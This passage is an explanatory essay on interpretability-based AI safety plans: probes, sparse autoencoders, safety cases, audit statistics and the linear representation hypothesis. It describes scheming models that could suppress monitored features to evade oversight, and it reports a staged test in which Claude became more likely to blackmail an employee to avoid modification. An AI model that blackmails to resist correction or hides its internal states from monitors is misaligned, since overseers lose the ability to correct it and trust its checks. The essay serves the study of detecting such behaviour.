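# Legible and stable internal representations as a premise of interpretability-based safety plans

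## Activations, features and the tools that read them

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI system. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a system is safe if it can tell tests from real use. Many safety plans therefore propose to inspect the system's internal activity to show that the system is not deceptive or dangerous. These plans need that activity to be legible, meaning that people or their tools can tell what it represents. Their interpretation must also still hold later.

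Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any input. The hard part is working out what the recorded numbers mean.

### Layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token goes through a stack of layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

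A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a piece of text. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and in large models d is in the thousands. Roughly speaking, each entry is the output of one neuron.

The weights come from two stages of training. Pre-training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. Nobody assigns a meaning to any entry of any activation at either stage. Because post-training changes the weights, a tool fitted to the model beforehand may not fit it afterwards.

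### Concepts as directions

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this text is about cats". Most interpretability research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy case with three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction". The dot product measures how far a new activation points along it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.70 and one of [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035, so the text that produced the first is probably about cats.

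The idea became popular through word vectors, lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word in a vocabulary. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big", added "small", and found that the nearest word to the result was "smallest". Earlier work had found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For such sums to work, the difference between the vectors for an adjective and its superlative must be roughly the same for different adjectives. The regularity was only approximate, and on a test of nearly 20,000 analogies, one of their models correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The test was harsh because it counted synonyms as errors, but the search also excluded the words in the question, which made it easier.

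Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the assumption in general form. A representation is linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. One reason to expect this, they argue, is that most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, but would need several steps if the feature had a more tangled form. The claim that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all are. Formal definitions of the hypothesis also differ in important ways.

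### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with yes-or-no labels, runs the model on them, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for the activations x of the "yes" texts and low for the rest. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a "yes". A probe that uses a single direction like this is called a linear probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2026 comparison of probe types, includes a version that needs no fitting. It stores the average activation of each class and compares the angles that a new activation makes with the two averages.

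Linear probing goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers because they take a measurement without changing the model. Alain and Bengio attached probes at many depths of ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the end of the network. Later layers cannot add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, so the error fell because later layers hold the same information, or less of it, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

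They also probed a small network for reading handwritten digits before training it, and found that its random early layers already cut probe error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not prove that training built the concept into the network, let alone that the network uses it.

Probes require little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than a single direction, performed about as well as a full language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. Google now runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

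Steering writes to the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction while the model is running and checks whether behaviour changes as the direction's label predicts. This tests whether the direction affects behaviour, whereas a probe can only find correlation. The same direction can be used for both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast a test with ordinary use. It works as a probe at unit length and as a steering vector when rescaled to the typical size of an activation. The probe's accuracy depends on where it reads the activations. At the last token of the prompt, it worked in the middle and later layers of five models, but in a sixth it was near chance everywhere beyond the first few layers.

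Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered its model Claude. In a staged scenario, Claude faced a damaging modification and found material it could use to blackmail the employee responsible. Adding a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, and adding a "calm" direction made Claude more likely to accept the change.

### Superposition

Neurons in language models rarely stand for a single concept, so researchers search for directions instead. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small model that Anthropic studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska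 and Gavves, 2024) mentions two other possible explanations. Features may have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons, and noise during training may push a network to spread one feature over several neurons.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. In its example, a layer with two neurons has to store three features, red, green and blue. Each activation of the layer is a point on a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length one from the centre, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. Red points right, to (1, 0), green points up and to the left, to (−0.5, 0.87), and blue points down and to the left, to (−0.5, −0.87). A colour is stored as the sum of the arrows for the features it contains, each scaled by the feature's strength.

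The dot product of an activation with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. Pure red gives 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The two unwanted readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them by setting negative numbers to zero. Red and green together have the activation (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half strength. All three at full strength cancel out, so white has the same activation as black, (0, 0). The scheme works only while at least one of the three features is absent, which is why superposition depends on sparsity, the condition that few features are active at once.

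The two neurons are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the sheet. The horizontal neuron outputs 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The vertical neuron outputs 0.87 for green, −0.87 for blue and 0 for red. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would find two units with mixed meanings and no sign of the three distinct features that the layer represents.

Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Interference there can be positive as well as negative, so the network also needs a small negative offset before the ReLU to push stray readings below zero. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements unprompted. They trained a tiny network to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them:

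| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | Four features, as two pairs of opposite arrows |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. It is at least mathematically possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for on-or-off features and well-spread directions in d dimensions, a reader of this simple kind can recover any combination of active features as long as their number stays below a limit on the order of √d (√d is 100 when d is 10,000). The limit is much higher if the active features form a random combination. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for superposition because they are seldom active at the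 same time, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds a concept that someone already thought to look for. An auditor who wants to know what else is in the model has to work out from the activations which directions represent concepts. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and it dates from work on vision in the 1990s. In autumn 2023, two papers applied it to language models with a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE): *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023).

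An SAE is a small two-layer network trained on a large store of saved activations. It holds a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. Each entry is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues use that word to distinguish dictionary entries from features, because a latent may not match anything the model uses.

1. The encoder computes how active each latent is. For latent i it takes the dot product of x with a learned detector, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. The result, fᵢ(x), is zero for nearly every latent.
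2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of dictionary directions: x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 
3. Training adjusts the detectors, directions and offsets to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …), where every direction has length one.

The first term in the last step is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter description. Some later designs limit the number of active latents directly. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of x that the sum does not capture.

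Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that had already been post-trained. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, but the reconstructions left up to about a third of the variation in the activations unexplained. One latent in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

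A latent has no label until a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and proposes one. The label is a hypothesis and can be poor. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write each label and then use it to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

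Intervening on a latent also tests its label. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, much as the label suggests. Labels of more abstract latents are less reliable for predicting the effects of an intervention. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic tried to make its model Claude Mythos Preview act less recklessly by blocking latents for security risks and unsafe code, but the model became more aggressive. Those latents had apparently been part of the reasoning that held it back, so their labels may have been right about the subject matter but misleading about the effect of blocking them.

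### Five claims in one premise

These tools rest on different assumptions. A probe requires only that its own concept lie along a stable direction. An SAE also requires that each activation break down into a few parts. An auditor who cites an SAE to show that a dangerous concept is absent must assume that the dictionary missed nothing important and that its labels are correct. That auditor must also take a position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, a question Bricken and colleagues left open.

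The assumptions can also fail separately. The colour example is linear by construction, yet it becomes unreadable once all three features are active. The premise that a model's internal representations are legible and stable therefore divides into five claims:

1. Linear: concepts are directions in activation space.
2. Sparse: only a few concepts are active at once.
3. Complete: the tools find all the concepts that matter.
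4. Unique: there is one correct set of concepts, and its members have the meanings that people give them.
5. Stable: a concept keeps its place and its meaning across contexts, further training and changes of scale.

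## How much legibility each kind of safety plan needs

Plans that rely on interpretability differ most in whether they aim to show that something dangerous is present in a model or that it is absent. One good finding can show presence, but showing absence requires complete coverage, because any concept the tools miss may be the dangerous one. An auditor whose tool reads only a twentieth of what a model represents may still find evidence of deception if it lies in that part. If repeated searches with the tool find nothing, the auditor still cannot rule out deception in the rest of the model.

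Even to show that a problem is present, an auditor needs more than a latent with a suggestive label. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power seeking and unsafe code, and showed that these influence the model's output in ways that fit their labels. But they warn that the existence of such latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. Any model that can follow a crime novel needs some concept of deception. The auditor also needs to know when the latent is active and what it does then. Unlike a search that finds nothing, finding the latent active while the model assures a user that some code is safe gives the auditor a lead, which they can follow up by inspecting the code.

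### The absence argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition comes from a British defence standard, which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies to AI (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute). Suppose a developer wants to use interpretability to rule out that a model is secretly planning to sabotage the developer's work. The argument has to run roughly like this:

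1. To plan sabotage, the model would have to represent something about it, such as an intention to deceive.
2. That representation has a form that the tools can express.
3. The tools' dictionary contains it.
4. Its label is correct.
5. The label stays correct in deployment and after any further training.
6. The latent did not activate.
7. Therefore the model did not plan sabotage.

For an SAE, premise 2 combines the linear and sparse claims, because an SAE can only represent a concept as one direction in a sum of a few directions. Premise 3 is the completeness claim, premise 4 depends on uniqueness, and premise 5 is the stability claim.

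Premises 1 and 6 depend on further assumptions. A model could do harm without representing it as harm, for example if training has given it a habit of writing insecure code. A latent might also stay inactive because the model has learned to suppress it, in which case its inactivity means very little.

Small doubts about the premises add up. If each of the first five is 95% likely to hold given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that the conclusion no longer follows from the monitor raising no alarm, which is different from the chance that the model is dangerous.

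Premise 3 has drawn the most direct criticism. *Safety Cases* (2024), which rates different kinds of safety argument, gives interpretability arguments "weak to moderate" practicality and "moderate" strength at best, because it is hard to rule out that the methods were too coarse to detect some unintended reasoning. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that risks often arise in edge cases. An account that covers a model's typical behaviour well can therefore be of little use for safety if it fails on the exceptions.

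*Safety Cases* gives an example of a single experiment that partly removes the need to search through the whole model. Researchers find an internal variable that represents the model's belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, turn it up, and watch what the model does. If the model then behaves badly, which anyone can see, it was probably only pretending to be aligned. But if the model keeps behaving well, the researchers still have to show that they turned up the right variable.

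There is also no agreed standard of proof. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches several arguments that a model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each argument rests on multiple assumptions, and researchers have not agreed on what evidence would validate those assumptions.

### Anthropic's sketch of an interpretability case

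In November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic worked through a hypothetical case of this type in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was Anthropic's term for models that could cause catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. A second sketch covers ways to limit the damage the model could do, on the assumption that it may be malign, and a third is about whether training rewards deception. The sketches are not company policy.

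In the interpretability sketch, the developer starts by using an SAE or a similar tool to look for two groups of features. "Features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are harmless in some settings and alarming in others. The developer finds both groups by having a language model label the dictionary and by noting which latents become active when someone instructs the model under study to misbehave or perturbs it until it does.

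The developer then tests the features on model organisms, which are models researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving, the misbehaviour probably depended on that feature. The sketch also includes contests in which a red team builds a flawed model designed to pass the tests, and a blue team tries to detect the flaw. The developer also uses steering to check whether the model acts differently when it represents its situation as real use rather than a test.

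Finally, the developer uses the features in a monitor that runs during deployment. An alarm triggers a detailed analysis of the session. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The claim is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine its overseers without setting off this monitor.

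To protect premise 6, the sketch requires that developers not train the model against the features the monitor uses, because such training would reward the model for hiding them. The sketch also assumes that a model without that training could not work out how to manipulate its own activations. Grosse notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that nobody yet knows clearly how to do so. He also says that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

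Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find features of high concern in the first place. Dictionary learning picks up only what occurs in its training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of the latent being active. Features of high concern, by definition, hardly ever activate. He considered several ways to get examples:

- Learn the features on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over.
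- Record the model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write.
- Instruct the model to behave badly, though a well-trained model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even then.
- Steer the model into bad behaviour, though it is unclear whether features from a steered model apply to the normal one.

Each of these depends more on stability, because the developer finds the feature in one setting and relies on it in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought features of medium concern would be easier. For example, a model lies harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman or a bluffing party game, and a deception feature found there might also activate when the model vouches for code with a hidden backdoor. Researchers would have to test this, and he thought they could probably gather enough evidence to consider the transfer likely, but hardly enough to be very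 confident.

Grosse agreed that finding such features was an open problem and that there might be no single feature that reliably indicates bad intent. The alarm could instead depend on several features, going off, for example, when "intent to carry out a harmful plan" is active and "these thoughts belong to a fictional character" is not. Another option is to monitor circuits, groups of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation.

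A combined rule would reduce false alarms, but the developer would then need two correct labels, and an error in the second could suppress an alarm that should sound. This would happen if the fiction feature activated by mistake, or if the model represented its own plan as a kind of role-play.

A different reader doubted the step from the model organisms to the deployed model. Switching off a feature may show that one flawed model's misbehaviour depended on it, but some other combination of features might still produce sabotage in another model, and a more intelligent model would have more ways to sabotage. Someone in the same discussion replied that, to meet this objection, a single feature would have to be necessary in every case of misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers would have to find it without much searching through those cases. In a dictionary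 of millions of latents, a long enough search will find something that fits by chance. If both conditions were met, the person who replied would be at least 80% confident that the monitor would catch any particular attempt at sabotage, but they thought it unlikely that such a feature would be found.

### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that catches 80% of flawed models is useful, but passing it is far from proof that a model is sound. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw and that the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed. The audit catches 80 of them and passes the other 20 along with the 900 sound models, so a model that passes has a 20 in 920 chance of being flawed, or about 2.2%. If the audit caught 99% of flawed models, it would pass only one, and the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

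In general, if p is the probability of a flaw before the audit and c is the catch rate, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

A developer starting from 10% needs a catch rate above about 91% to get below 1%, and a little over 99% to get below 0.1%.

False alarms weaken the evidence from a failed audit much more than the evidence from a passed one. If the 80% audit also fails one sound model in twenty, the chance that a passing model is flawed rises only from 2.2% to 2.3%. But 45 of the 125 models that fail are sound, so a failure is a reason to investigate further before concluding that the model is flawed.

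The harder problem is that nobody knows how often the tools catch real flaws, because researchers measure the catch rate on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given flaws. Suppose the tools cannot express one flaw in ten and catch 99% of the rest. About 11 of the 100 flawed models would then pass, and a model that passed would have a 1.2% chance of being flawed, more than ten times the chance if the tools caught 99% of all flaws. Repeating the audit would not catch the flaws the tools cannot express, but a different kind of evidence might, if it has different blind spots.

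### What the other plans require

**Checking every feature.** The most demanding plan, called enumerative safety, is to check every feature in a model and confirm that none is dangerous. This plan needs all five claims to hold fully. The list of features will be incomplete if a concept is not a direction or if the dictionary missed a direction. If two equally good dictionaries divide the same activations differently, it is unclear which list the auditor should check. Ordinary models contain a concept of deception, so the auditor would also have to check how the model uses each feature.

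Chris Olah argues in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that the field must solve superposition before it can pursue its longer-term aims. Much of that work remained in 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. At that count, the largest dictionary Anthropic had built for Claude 3 Sonnet was at best about 3% complete.

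**Formal proofs.** Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how tiny transformers work to prove that their accuracy is at least a certain value. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and these were trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, but four numbers between 0 and 63 allow about 17 million inputs, and text allows far more. Knowing how the network works allows a shorter proof, because one step can cover many inputs.

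A proof can use any correct account of the mechanism, even if the features are not linear or sparse. But it has to bound the effect of everything that could change the result, including the parts of the network that look like noise. Gross and colleagues found that the allowances for such noise compound and weaken the guarantee. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property being proved, which exists for "picks the largest number" but not yet for "does not deceive anyone".

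The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wants computers to find and check **heuristic arguments**, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument estimates how a network behaves by treating quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to, and corrects the estimate as it accounts for more of the network's structure. One aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to show up in tests. Nobody has to read the argument, so the plan doesn't need labels or a correct set of concepts, but the argument must still capture whatever structure produces the catastrophe.

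**Redirecting the goal.** John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 to "retarget the search". He supposes that a capable AI will contain a general process for finding ways to reach a goal, with the goal as a replaceable input. Researchers would find that input and replace it with their own goal, expressed in the model's concepts. They need to find only the search process and the concept for the new goal, so completeness hardly matters, but uniqueness matters a great deal because a label for "what people want" that is right on ordinary examples may no longer match what people want when a powerful search looks for the most extreme way to satisfy it.

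**Eliciting knowledge and detecting lies.** These plans try to read off what an AI knows, and ARC illustrates the difficulty with a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. A probe trained on examples labelled by people could learn to detect whether the diamond is there, or whether someone watching the video would think it is. The two agree on every example that people label correctly and differ only when the camera fools them. The plan needs to read only one concept, but that concept has to be the model's own belief, and the reading has to stay valid on questions that people cannot check. Some methods look for the belief without using labels.

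**Monitoring with probes.** Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. A linear probe for requests to make a weapon needs one direction that reliably predicts such requests in real traffic, even if the direction represents something merely correlated with them. After further training of the model, the developer can retest and refit the probe. Correlation is no longer enough if the developer cites a lack of detections as evidence that a model never deceives its users, since this is the absence argument again.

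**Flagging unusual activity.** An anomaly detector records a model's activations on trusted inputs and raises an alarm when new ones look different. ARC's version checks whether the explanation for the model's normal behaviour still covers the new case. The vault's camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there, so a video that shows one for some other reason counts as an anomaly. The developer doesn't have to identify any concepts in the activations. However, dangerous activity must look different from ordinary novelty, and it must be absent when the model processes the trusted inputs. If the model was already scheming when the developer recorded those activations, the detector treats scheming as normal.

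To study what training changed in a model, researchers run the same text through the versions from before and after training and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can examine the difference or steer with it to exaggerate whatever the training changed. This narrows the search, since most of the model stays roughly the same. The method works only if the two versions are similar enough to compare, and subtraction cancels out any flaw that was already in the earlier version.

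**Searching for clues in an audit.** Interpretability only has to suggest where to look. An auditor might notice a latent about flattery active in an unexpected place, write prompts to investigate, and find an example of bad behaviour that can be understood without interpretability. The auditor would waste some time if the latent's label were wrong and miss some leads if the dictionary were incomplete.

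The table compares the plans' requirements, which vary with the exact method. "No" means that the plan can work without the claim, though the claim could still help.

| Plan | Linear | Sparse | Complete | Unique | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring to show absence (Grosse's sketch) | For every dangerous concept | Yes | For every dangerous concept | Labels must be correct | In deployment and after updates |
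| Checking every feature | For all concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the next change to the model |
| Formal proof | No | No | Must bound everything that affects the result | No | New proof after each change |
| Heuristic argument | No | No | Must capture what causes the behaviour | No | New argument after each change |
| Redirecting the goal | No, if researchers can find and edit the goal | No | No | The goal must mean what people mean by it | Must hold under a powerful search |
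| Eliciting knowledge, detecting lies | For most current methods | No | No | Must be the model's own belief | From checkable to uncheckable questions |
| Monitoring with probes | For one concept | No | No | A correlation is enough | Across real traffic |
| Flagging unusual activity | No | No | Must cover the activity where danger shows | No | Normal activity must stay recognisable |
| Comparing before and after training | No | No | Only for what changed | No | The versions must be comparable |
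| Searching for clues | No | No | No | No | For the length of the audit |

A plan that needs little legibility is worthwhile only if it also beats the alternatives. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that the goals of interpretability, especially countering deception, are probably better pursued by other means. An auditor who can find the same flaw by talking to the model has little need for an SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that better training may reduce the need to look inside models, but expects interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

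The disagreement is partly about what to compare interpretability with. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda expects that current research will not produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". If neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is reliable, it makes sense to use both, and interpretability is worth including if it catches some of what the tests miss.

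### What Anthropic asks of interpretability

In 2025 Amodei announced a goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-run aim to a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, and other flaws. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too fast for it to be ready in time. Detecting "most" problems is a modest standard here, because an audit with an 80% catch rate meets it and still leaves the 2.2% in the example above.

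Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires less than that. The version in force since July mentions interpretability once, in the company's plans for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it will assess Claude's tendencies systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and red-teaming. The policy sets no catch rate and has no rule for withdrawing a model when certain features activate. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers of high-stakes systems make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage. That argument would probably include evidence that the models do not tend to deceive, but the policy does not specify how to obtain it. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists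 too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets that the company has met, changed or dropped, includes a more specific goal. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability by October 2026 in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This goal belongs in the bottom row of the table, where interpretability is a source of clues. Even so, the company had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, but high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability, partly because applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before its release.

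Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), interpretability had by then become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) included evidence from it. The company had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended.

Anthropic's first full attempt at a safety case for misalignment, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, also moved away from self-contained arguments. The 60-page report took six months and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Sam Bowman, 2025) says that the usual division into separate arguments about capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025)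 describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Nanda's team has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now picks problems where it can measure on today's models whether interpretability helps.

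## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

Several of the plans above require at least one concept to be represented linearly. But researchers use "linear" for several different claims, and evidence for one may not support a plan that depends on another.

### Some concepts or all of them

The weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis come from Smith (2024), *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form holds that some or many features are directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Researchers had found many linear features, but mostly with tools designed to find only linear features.

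Checking every feature in a model requires the strong form. Using a probe to detect weapon requests requires neither form, because the developer can test directly whether that feature is linear. Knowing that some features are linear wouldn't tell the developer whether this one is.

Smith also argues that a network could store everything as directions and still be hard to understand. For example, a direction might count how many times the network has repeated some internal procedure. It would have a precise role in the computation but correspond to nothing in the text, so someone reading the passages that activate it would struggle to label it.

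One of Smith's reasons for doubting the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program probably represents the board, but it doesn't need to represent the rule for moving knights, because its circuits can produce legal knight moves without such a representation. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit in this way, an auditor would find neither a direction nor any other representation of it.

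### Pairs, probes and steering

Even for a single concept, "linear" has at least three meanings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out:

1. **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ in the same direction.
2. **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
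3. **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Veitch (2023) points out in a talk on the work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that these three have no obvious connection. An example with two features, based on an illustration in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, shows that the second and third can require different vectors. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), so the activation for a happy cat is (1.6, 0.8). The dot product with the cat arrow is 1.6 instead of 1, because the two arrows aren't perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy arrow and gives exactly 1. But it would make a poor steering vector, since adding it to an activation raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94. The right vector for steering is the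 cat arrow, which changes only "cat".

The same direction can serve as both a probe and a steering vector if it overlaps little with other directions. In general, though, probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two change by different rules when the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One of its examples is a well-known study of how models refuse requests. One experiment in that study added a vector to the activations, and another removed the activations' component along that vector's direction. The vector's length affects only the first experiment. Both experiments worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction,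 although they test different claims.

Park and colleagues prove that the three senses fit together at the very end of a model. In its last step, a model takes the dot product of the final activation x with an output vector u for each word, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

x · (u_queen − u_king).

If the difference between "woman" and "man" points in the same direction as the differences between other such pairs, that shared direction is a linear probe for the gender of the next word. A steering vector for gender needs a positive dot product with that direction and a dot product of zero with the directions of concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Adding this vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the French "reine" more likely relative to "queen". Park and colleagues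 also define the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular. Under this measure, the probe and the steering vector are the same.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, using word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and translation. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, the differences between paired words aligned much better than the differences between random words. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal representation also changed its predictions. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king", but adding enough of the female direction made it "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. A French-to-Spanish direction built from single words also separated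 passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia.

The proof covers only the final layer, because it relies on the step that turns activations into words. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, but monitors often read them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory explains linear structure in the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a full explanation for this mismatch.

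Park and colleagues found that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under their measure, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern is weak evidence for linear representation. The results for probes and steering don't depend on this pattern.

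### Storing a concept and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish how a layer stores features from how a reader extracts them. Storage is linear if the activation is a scaled sum of feature directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' definition. The features are linearly readable if each one also has a probe whose dot product with the activation is within a small error ε of the feature's true strength, whatever combination of features is active.

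Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active at once. The number of dimensions the layer needs depends on the reader:

- With non-linear reading, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from 2006 in a field called compressed sensing.
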